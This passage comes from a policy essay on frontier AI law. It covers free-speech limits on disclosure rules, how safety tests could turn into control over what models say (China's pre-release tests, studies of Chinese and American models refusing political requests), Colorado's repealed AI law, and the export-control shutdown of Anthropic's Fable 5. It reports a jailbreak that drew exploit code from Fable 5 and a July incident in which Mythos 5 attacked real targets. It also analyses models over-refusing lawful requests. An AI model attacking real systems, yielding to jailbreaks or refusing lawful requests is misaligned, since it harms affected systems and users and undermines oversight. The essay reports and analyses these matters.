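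SB 53 comes closest to the third duty when it requires developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. California could argue that this only makes a company report what it did and concluded, and that a developer may write that its model is safe, whereas glyphosate sellers would have had to give customers a warning they disputed. That difference is real, but the climate ruling suggests it may not be enough to save the requirement. Companies could presumably have written that climate change posed little risk to their finances, and the Ninth Circuit still found the reporting duty probably unconstitutional.

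The narrow definition of catastrophic risk should also help, because whether a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon is a more precise question than whether online content harms children. But developers still have to predict what attackers would do with that help. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. A law could follow that advice by requiring developers to disclose their test results and the threshold at which they would withhold a model, without requiring them to judge whether the model is dangerous overall.

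Legislators should also write each duty so that it can survive if a court strikes down another. The climate ruling preserved some emissions reports while blocking others. In Oregon, by contrast, the trial judge struck down all 12 reporting items after hearing arguments about only one, because the state had failed to argue in time that the court should treat them separately. The state won on appeal, but a frontier law could lose its test reports for the same reason if a court objected to the risk opinions it requires.

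### Confidential reports to an agency

A law can require a developer to report a danger to officials without making the developer address the public. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit distinguished reports to an agency from disclosures directly to other people. It saw "several compelling reasons" to apply strict scrutiny to an agency report only when the law forces someone to make a political or ideological statement. Two other appeals courts had already applied this approach, one to a tax form about cash payments and the other to investment managers' reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

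On that approach, an incident report under SB 53 should be fairly safe because it resembles the reports that medical device manufacturers send to the FDA when a product injures someone. A requirement to give a confidential opinion on catastrophic risk is less certain to survive. Part of the Appeal's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* reads *Stolfi* as reserving strict scrutiny for political or ideological reports, but the Ninth Circuit had applied strict scrutiny to the child-risk reports even though they were confidential. Confidentiality therefore improves a law's chances but doesn't guarantee that it survives.

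The Supreme Court may change the rules again. On 22 June 2026 it asked for the federal government's views on the drug companies' appeal from *Stolfi*. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*, interprets the request as a sign that the Court is considering the case. A ruling for the companies could weaken the argument for lighter review of agency reports and remove a precedent Bernal relied on. California's supporters say AB 2013 would still be lawful under the Ninth Circuit's older decisions, including the one on phone radiation.

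Confidential reports also make it harder for the public to check a developer's claims. One compromise is for the company to report to an agency, which then publishes the information. The Supreme Court recommended something similar in *Riley* (1988), when it struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of their collections had gone to charity. The Court said the state could publish the fundraisers' financial forms without making them say anything unwanted to donors.

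Oregon's drug price law works this way, but the agency may publish trade secrets only if the public interest requires it. By May 2020 manufacturers had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports, and the agency had never published any of the information those claims covered. A frontier AI law with the same exception could survive a free speech challenge and still leave the public with very little information, unless it limited what developers could call secret and gave someone independent the power to check their claims.

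## How safety rules can become control over what models say

Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks does not restrict anyone's opinions, but some critics oppose making such tests compulsory because they expect officials to move on to political content once developers need their permission. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, made this argument about the review that the White House was considering in May 2026. One administration might ask a developer to show that its model has safeguards against building cyberweapons, and a later one might demand that it "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X". The developer would find it hard to refuse, because it earns nothing from the model until officials allow the release.

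### From a hazard test to a missing answer

Critics argue that safety testing could end up restricting what models say. Congress or the president would first create a body to test models for physical or cyber hazards and let it hold back a release. Officials would later widen the definition of "harm" to include bias or misinformation. Developers would then train their models to pass the wider test, and the models would stop giving some lawful answers.

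Loesel thinks such a power will inevitably become political, but each step depends on a decision that someone could make differently. If a statute lists the hazards, as the three state laws do in defining catastrophic risk, officials would need a new law before they could test for misinformation. A statute that told an agency to prevent "harmful outputs" would let the agency decide what counts as harmful. The third step is the most predictable, because a developer that needs to pass a test will train its model to pass. How many lawful answers the model stops giving then depends on how closely they resemble the forbidden ones and how serious the consequences of a mistake are.

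Suppose a developer earns v from each answer, pays a fine F if the answer was forbidden, and pays R if it refuses a lawful request. It does better to refuse whenever the chance that the answer is forbidden is higher than:

q = (v + R) ÷ (F + R)

A rule that punishes only forbidden answers can lead a company to refuse far more than the rule forbids, which lawyers call collateral censorship. In a hypothetical example, a company earns one cent per answer, is fined $1,000 for each forbidden answer and faces no penalty for refusing. To maximize profit, it should refuse any request whose answer has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being forbidden. A $10 penalty for each wrongful refusal would raise that threshold to about 1 in 100.

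A model may refuse to answer for reasons other than a rule. If a law forbids chatbots to insult the president and a model will not write an insult, the law has banned the answer directly. If the model also refuses to list the president's failed policies, its developer has over-complied. A company might also keep its model away from politics because customers complain, and repealing the law would not change that. In other cases, the model may lack the information. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, counted some replies as refusals when the model had only said that it did not know the person.

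### China's tests before release

China has the fullest working example of a safety test that covers political content. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the government's 2023 rules for generative AI, which require models to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to incite subversion, harm the nation's image or undermine national unity. Before launch, a service open to the public must go through a security assessment and registration with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

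*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation, explains how to carry out the assessment and lists 31 risks. Eight come under the heading of socialist core values, which covers subversion and harm to the national image as well as terrorism, pornography and "false and harmful information". Nine concern discrimination, and the rest include privacy, trade secrets and unreliable medical advice. The list doesn't name biological weapons or cyberattacks.

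| Material the provider prepares | Minimum size | Standard to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 90% of sampled answers are free of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | It refuses no more than 5% |
| Keywords | 10,000 | At least 200 for each risk under socialist core values, updated weekly |

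The main test must include at least 50 questions on each of the eight risks under socialist core values, or 400 in all. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a model could get half of those 400 wrong and still score 90% if it made no other mistakes. The separate refusal test is therefore stricter on political content.

A model cannot pass the test by refusing everything political, because the questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. Its developer has to teach it acceptable replies. But the limit on refusals may be easy to meet. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, says that companies most likely write these questions themselves, so a model can pass and still refuse harmless questions close to a sensitive subject.

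Officials also run their own tests. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* draws on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. Companies gave the authorities test accounts, and some had to fine-tune a model several times before the CAC was satisfied. One lawyer said a company could not really fail, since it could adjust the model and try again.

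The registry began in 2022 with recommendation algorithms, whose providers had ten working days after launch to file. The 2023 rules largely repeated the earlier wording, but the process for chatbots became much stricter. Loesel is therefore right that a light registration duty can become close to a licence with little change in the text. Scholars disagree about how closely the chatbot process resembles a licence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment found that regulators withheld acceptance until satisfied with a model, while Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said that many companies merely had to register.

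By 28 February 2026, 796 generative AI services had completed the filing, according to Digital Policy Alert, so the system lets many products through. The government publishes only the successful filings, and outsiders cannot tell how many developers changed their models' answers to have a filing accepted.

### What Chinese models refuse and distort

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally in 100 separate conversations for each model. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused 10–60% of the questions, while the others refused at most 2.8%. Of the Chinese models' responses, 8–22% were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the others. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

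Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English to test whether the Chinese models refused because they had learned from text that was already censored. Refusals fell, but the difference between the two languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. Chinese and foreign models also differed much less on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that a general lack of skill was not the main cause. Regulation is the most plausible explanation, although a comparison of nine models cannot prove it.

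Liu, Yu and colleagues isolate the political element better in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026). They asked ten models for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Four large Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of the same requests about a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about invented places. Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, then refused to help with the same petition in Chinese cities.

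The Chinese models were especially likely to refuse to help people organise, even in support of the government. They refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people for the government's side, compared with 23.6% of requests only to express support. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors concentrated on posts that could bring people together and left up a lot of criticism.

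The models were less tolerant of criticism than those censors. They refused 41.7% of requests to criticise a government without mobilising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify such requests rather than fulfil them, the three that never refused this task correctly classified 95.2% as not mobilising anyone. The models could therefore make the distinction but did not act on it. Over-compliance would explain this well, although Liu and colleagues could not rule out training data or general safety training as causes.

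Their broader comparison was inconclusive. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points wider for political requests than for other harmful requests, but this difference was not statistically significant and disappeared when they left out two American models. The evidence for political control comes more from which requests the Chinese models refuse than from how many they refuse.

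CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries other than China and analysed Taiwan separately. The models replaced a substantial part of about one answer in ten with material about China, often official slogans. On the ten most affected topics, the share was 24% in English and 59% in Mandarin.

The four companies work under the same national rules, yet their models behaved differently. On those ten topics, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave such answers 41% of the time in English and 83% in Mandarin, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 stayed at about 14% in both. Developers apparently have some freedom over how far they go, except on Taiwan, where all four did badly. The figures are approximate because CEIAS asked each question only once, used Claude to score the answers, and reached the models through an intermediary that may have added its own instructions.

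### What carries over to a country with independent courts

China is poor evidence for the first half of Loesel's path because its officials did not begin with weapons and then move to opinions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that "AI safety" in China largely meant content control until about 2023, when more senior experts began to call for work on catastrophic risks. Even the 2022 registry was for services that could influence public opinion.

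The second half applies better to the United States. American developers, too, would train their models to pass a compulsory test and would over-comply if they were punished only for bad answers. The main difference is that an American developer could go to court to challenge an order to change its model's politics, and would have strong First Amendment arguments.

However, courts help only when somebody sues. Liu and colleagues note that people can find and count deleted posts, whereas only the user who made the request sees a refusal. If a developer quietly trained its model to avoid a subject, there would be no official order to challenge, and most users would not know that anything was missing.

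A country can also import another government's restrictions without passing any rule. The Jamestown Foundation describes a Ugandan chatbot, built by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models, that repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* in which several American models, including versions of Claude and GPT, could also reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. This shows that the material was in their training data, but not that their answers endorse it.

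### Colorado's law on discriminatory decisions

The main American lawsuit about ideology in AI challenges a Colorado law on discrimination, SB 24-205, which the governor signed in May 2024. The law covered systems that make or strongly influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans or education. It required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unintended effects on protected groups (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

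xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. Its complaint said the law would make developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. Its argument was about equal protection, not free speech. It said that the law compelled discrimination, because companies would have to adjust their models' outputs by race or sex to avoid unequal results. It also objected to an exemption for systems that a company uses only to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. In its own announcement, the Justice Department (2026) accused such laws of forcing "woke DEI ideology" into products.

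Suppose a hiring tool recommends 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants. If the tool penalizes career breaks that are irrelevant to the job, removing that penalty makes it fairer and more accurate. But if the developer instead raises women's scores until the percentages match, the developer is treating applicants differently because of their sex. The Justice Department feared the second response. That fear is reasonable when a law covers unintended effects, but a duty of reasonable care does not obviously require equal percentages.

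xAI's complaint about speech is weaker for a tool that scores loan applications than for a general chatbot, because a credit score does not express a view about race. But if an employer might use a chatbot such as xAI's Grok to sort job applications, the developer might change how the chatbot discusses race and sex with everyone.

No court decided which side was right. Colorado and xAI jointly asked for a pause in enforcement, and a magistrate judge granted it in late April, according to HR Dive (2026). LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed the law on 14 May and replaced it with SB 26-189. The draft replacement relied on informing people. According to Rocky Mountain Voice's summary of the draft, a person who lost a job or loan after an automated decision would get a plain explanation within 30 days and could ask for a human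 review. Companies would have 90 days to correct a violation before facing penalties.

The lawsuit probably added pressure, but it was not the only reason for the change. Governor Jared Polis and the technology industry had wanted to revise the law since he signed it, and in March he proposed dropping its bias audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that xAI's case was still open in October. By then, business groups were asking the attorney general to revisit the rules for carrying out the new law, partly because they had so little time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The old law remained a political target after its repeal. In July, Sequeira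 (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that a federal proposal against state AI laws named it.

Colorado's law shows how hard it would be to agree on the second step of Loesel's path. The state's legislature saw the law as protection from discrimination, while the Justice Department saw a political ideology in it. An agency with power over releases could adopt either view. The law does not show that tests for weapons or cyberattacks lead to control of opinions, because it did not grow out of such a test.

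### Election deepfakes and state chatbot bills

In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal district court struck down California's law on election deepfakes, which are realistic but fake images, audio or video. FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) explains that the court objected to both the law's limits on AI-generated political content and its disclosure requirements. The court held that the First Amendment protects satire, parody and criticism of officials even when people make them with new technology.

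This is a much clearer case of political content control than Colorado's law, and it shows that an American court can stop such control. But California's rule covered content from the start, so this case also provides little evidence of how a hazard test might expand.

FIRE raises similar objections to state bills that would require labels on lawful AI-generated material, warnings that a chatbot is not human, or checks on users' ages. Some bills would ban developers from training a chatbot to provide "emotional support". That phrase could lead to over-compliance, because a developer could not be sure whether a kind reply to someone whose dog had died was illegal, and the safe course would be to make the chatbot colder with everyone.

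FIRE prefers enforcing existing laws against fraud, defamation and discrimination, with narrow new laws where there are real gaps. Its complaints are about expression and access, and it does not discuss weapons-related tests.

### Federal pressure on models' politics

The Trump administration opposes state rules it regards as ideological, but it has also tried to influence the politics of AI models. In July 2025 the president signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It told federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and treated diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers.

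The order applies only to federal purchases, so a developer may still sell any model to the public. A government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to restrict what others may read. But maintaining a separate model for the government costs money. If a company instead trained its ordinary model to qualify, the public would also get the version that federal buyers preferred.

Cooper and colleagues report that a second order, in December 2025, criticised state rules that could "embed ideological bias within models" and accused Colorado of forcing models to give false results. No accepted measure of neutrality exists, which is as much a problem for the White House as for Colorado.

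CAISI, the federal body that tests models for cyber and biological hazards, also scores Chinese models for political content. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. Some narratives are easy to check, such as the false claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist, but others, such as claims about Taiwan's status, mix facts with political judgements.

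This is the closest American example of the second step in Loesel's path, because one agency measures both hazards and political content. Loesel nevertheless recommends CAISI's voluntary tests as the safe alternative to a compulsory review. The recommendation makes sense as long as CAISI cannot block a release. Users can treat its scores as a warning about a foreign government's influence, and a developer can ignore them. If Congress gave CAISI a veto, it would be wise to bar the agency from considering political scores, or to assign the political scoring to another body.

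### When "censorship" is the right word

Critics use the word censorship for very different rules. The table compares three tests that a government might require.

| Test | What officials would measure | How a developer would pass | Lawful answers at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Whether the model gives practical help that is otherwise hard to get | Withhold specialised instructions | Some questions about viruses and vaccines |
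| Discriminatory decisions | Whether a system treats groups differently without good reason | Change the criteria or the data | Few, unless the rule also changes a general chatbot |
| Political viewpoint | Whether answers match officials' idea of truth or balance | Train the model towards that idea | Opinions, satire and disputed facts |

The censorship label fully fits the viewpoint test, because a developer can pass only by changing the political slant of the model's answers. It is mostly misleading for the discrimination test, since a bank's lending software doesn't express opinions. A broad rule could still affect what a chatbot says about race or sex.

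The biological test does lead developers to withhold information, so calling it censorship is not absurd. But the information is narrow, and people with opposite politics can agree on whether instructions would help someone make a weapon. The main danger is excessive caution. A developer could make its model refuse most questions about viruses to avoid any risk of failing the test, and students and doctors would then lose useful answers.

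### Lawful requests that American models refuse

Refusals on social issues were fairly rare in leading models by 2025. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) followed several models from July to September that year. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and the newer GPT-5 only 1.2%, so refusals do not necessarily increase as models become more capable. DeepSeek refused only 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, but its refusals were concentrated on subjects such as free speech in China and suffering under communist rule.

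Liu and colleagues found that the four American models they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, refused 22.9% of lawful requests for help with political activity in China and none of the matching requests about a foreign democracy. The models refused 15.0% of requests for help organising people but only 0.5% of requests for help expressing an opinion. No American law requires these refusals. The developers may have wanted to protect users from arrest, or the models may have learned to treat Chinese politics as dangerous.

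These results support the critics' claim that caution can spread to lawful requests. They also show that this can happen without a government test, so blocking new laws would not prevent it. Neither study compared the same model with and without safety training, which would be the best way to measure how many refusals the training causes.

Anthropic reports a score of 94% for political even-handedness, according to Fortune, but Anthropic designed the evaluation. A law requiring tests for biological weapons risks could also require independent testers to ask harmless questions about viruses and vaccines and publish how often the model failed to answer them.

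Testers would have to check whether each reply gave the user the help they had asked for, because counting refusals would miss evasive answers. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' political answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, for example by sending the user to official channels. In English the figure was 2%.

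## How approval power can be used against particular companies

Officials who can hold back a model could ask its developer to change the model's political answers, but they could also ask for a cheaper government contract, a job for an ally or an end to public criticism. The developer has good reason to agree and keep quiet, because a public fight would delay the release.

Suppose a new model would earn its developer $10 million a day and a court needs 60 days to overturn an unlawful block. The developer loses $600 million while it waits, even if it is certain to win. If officials would approve the model at once in return for a favour, any favour that costs less than $600 million is cheaper than suing. The developer will also need the same officials' approval for its next model a few months later.

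Even without a licensing law, a legally voluntary process can work the same way if officials have another power they can use against companies that decline. In June 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary process and, ten days later, used export controls to force a model off the market.

### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to learn why its model qualified.

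The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The public could wait considerably longer than 30 days, because the partners get the model first.

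Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This protects developers less than it seems to, because officials can still restrict a model under another law, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers. The order also creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer could not sue merely because officials ignored section 3(c).

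### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use and Mythos 5 was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and that nobody had objected.

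Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy had first mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

The two sides give different accounts of 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, and that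 Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence, "until further notice", before giving any foreign person access to either model, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models worldwide.

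On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although it also stopped more harmless coding requests. The company made four commitments to the government:

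- early access for official testers to its most capable models and their safeguards
- quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work on a shared, voluntary standard for the industry

Dedicated teams for "shared government priorities" and a "significant compute allocation" go well beyond repairing one jailbreak, though all of this relates to security and some of it continued earlier cooperation. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick's letter of 26 June had mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" without elaborating. Lutnick also reserved the right in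 the letter to change the list of approved users "at any time".

### Whether the danger justified the controls

Officials had real reasons to worry. Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The administration had the NSA check Amazon's findings and believed it had "proof". The letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the technology.

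Trust between the government and Anthropic had also weakened. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off that company's access when the government asked.

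Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. Amazon's technique had led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic reported that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

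Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop almost every new release. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours with the American government, AISI and private organisations, and none of the testers had found a jailbreak that opened up a wide range of cyber abilities.

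An administration official told Axios that other models did not pass the bar set by Mythos. This is a reasonable answer to the comparison with weaker models, since a small flaw in the safeguards matters more when the model is more dangerous. But the public evidence does not show that Amazon's technique reached any ability unique to Mythos. If officials feared that the safeguards as a whole were inadequate, it is odd that a filter aimed mainly at one technique was enough to bring Fable back. The July incident at AISI, in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets, is a reason to worry about the underlying model, but it happened with safeguards off and involved no jailbreak.

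Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he indicated that CAISI does such assessments. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government may have had other evidence, but it did not give Anthropic the details in its letter, and outsiders cannot check it.

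### Why OpenAI's delay matters

The administration had been fighting with Anthropic for months. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the government had labelled it a "supply chain risk", which barred the military from using its models. Some observers therefore suspected retaliation. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks denied any connection and said the government had issued the controls reluctantly after Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

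OpenAI then had trouble with the government too, although it was on much better terms with the White House. Two White House offices asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the first time the government had made such a request before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month. It had thought it might need to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On 26 June it released the model to about 20 companies.

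DW reports that officials worried that foreign militaries and intelligence services might use such models to find software flaws. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* described the limited release as a response to a government request and objected to making this kind of process the "long-term default". The administration agreed to a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the limited one.

OpenAI's experience weakens the theory that the administration acted only to punish an enemy. It also suggests how strong informal requests had become. Two weeks after the Fable shutdown, the government got OpenAI to hold back its best model without issuing an order. OpenAI may have agreed partly because it shared the security concern, but it clearly disliked the arrangement.

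The government still treated OpenAI more gently. Anthropic lost a model that customers were already using, while OpenAI could start with a small group and expand. Officials may have been harder on Anthropic because of the old dispute, because Mythos was more dangerous or because OpenAI cooperated sooner. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell which reason mattered most, so favouritism is hard to prove and honest officials can't show that they were fair.

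### Licensing without a licensing law

In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next frontier developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. An official had already told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration. These statements come close to describing a licensing requirement for the most capable models.

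The legal basis for using those tools is doubtful. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs an export licence. Kessler confirmed that no other department had to approve it, whereas the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also concluded that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. But the controls ended after 18 days, which is very little time for a court to decide such a case.

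Dean Ball had judged the June order to be de facto licensing when Trump signed it. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, written during the shutdown, he argued that a frontier developer now needed "an explicit green light from the government", whatever the order said. He thought Anthropic was naive to rely on the order's text during its bitter dispute with the administration. He also thought White House officials were badly placed to judge how serious a jailbreak was, because they had little time, little technical knowledge and strong feelings about the company.

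Critics on the right and left reached similar conclusions. At the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) says in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that the system may be worse than an "FDA for AI". The FDA has to tie its decisions to specific risks and follow an established procedure, while Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Londoño also thinks companies that decline the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case supports this prediction only in part, because the framework did not exist yet and Anthropic had already given the government access for testing.

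The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the argument from the left. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it worries about what a president could do in secret with the same power. Officials could demand changes to a model's political answers, give early access to the Republican Party but not the Democrats, or delay a rival of a company in which the president's family had invested. The Fable case provides no evidence that any of these hypothetical abuses happened, but it does show that the public might not find out if they did.

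Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) had warned about this in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, in May, when the White House called off an earlier signing of the order. They argued that without a settled process, the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that varied by case. After a serious cyber incident, it would then write rules in a panic. The events of June fit that warning well. Signing the order did not prevent them, since officials still had until August to design the framework.

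The White House finished its framework for testing AI models on time but would not disclose what it contained or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the secrecy gives an advantage to the large companies that have read it. The preview mostly left out developers of open-source models.

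### Whether a statute would be safer

The government shut down the Fable model by stretching an export law that Congress had passed in 2018, not by using a testing law. Critics of mandatory testing can fairly cite the case as a warning about giving officials power over releases, but refusing to create a testing power would have left the government just as free to act.

Londoño, Ball, the Center for American Progress and Anthropic all want Congress to pass a law that limits officials as well as developers. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei released a proposal for a law on frontier testing around the time of the launch. The table compares the two June arrangements with a hypothetical approval law that has the kind of safeguards courts expect in a licensing scheme.

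| | Export controls on Fable 5 | Voluntary framework in the June order | Approval law with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None published | Classified benchmark | Published before review starts |
| Time limit | "Until further notice" | Up to 30 days of access before release to trusted partners | Fixed; the developer may release if the agency misses it |
| Reasons | No details in the letter | Officials share assessments "as appropriate" | Written explanation of any refusal |
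| Appeal | A lawsuit, with no special deadline | No enforceable rights under the order | Quick decision by a judge |

The deadline and the quick appeal would weaken an official's bargaining position most. If the developer in the earlier example could get a ruling in ten days instead of 60, waiting would cost it $100 million instead of $600 million, and it could afford to refuse many more demands. Published standards would also help a judge see whether officials had treated two similar models differently.

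These limits would not remove politics altogether. Londoño notes that even the FDA can impose extra reviews for political reasons, and a company that expects to need approval every few months may still prefer not to sue. The best argument against passing a law is that it would give every future administration a power that few would dare to exercise without it. This argument is less convincing because Kessler's testimony suggests that developers of the strongest models already cannot safely release them without asking.

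A review before release would not have been enough in this case, because Amazon reported the jailbreak after the model was public. Officials who learn of a serious danger at that stage may have to act within hours. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review. Congress could, for example, make emergency suspensions expire after seven days unless a judge extended them. Under that rule, the government would have had to defend its evidence about Fable by 19 June, 11 days before it lifted the controls.

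The same limits would have to apply to export controls and any other power that officials can use to stop a release. Otherwise, an agency that lost in court under the new law could immediately send the company another letter from the Commerce Department to stop the release.

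## How these arguments have changed frontier AI law

A politician can describe a 90-day review as time for hospitals and banks to repair their software, or as time for China to catch up. Lawmakers who hear only the second description will notice the drawback of the delay and may overlook its benefit. A framing can also bring in new allies. Parents with no view on computing thresholds may join a campaign about children, and free speech groups may join one about censorship. If enough of these allies object to the same burden, legislators can satisfy them by removing the power that causes it, such as the power to ban a release, require an audit or impose a large fine.

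It is hard to prove that an argument caused a particular change, because legislators also respond to money, new evidence and the risk of a lawsuit. But comparing successive drafts shows which powers legislators removed and whether the reasons politicians gave fit the changes they made.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

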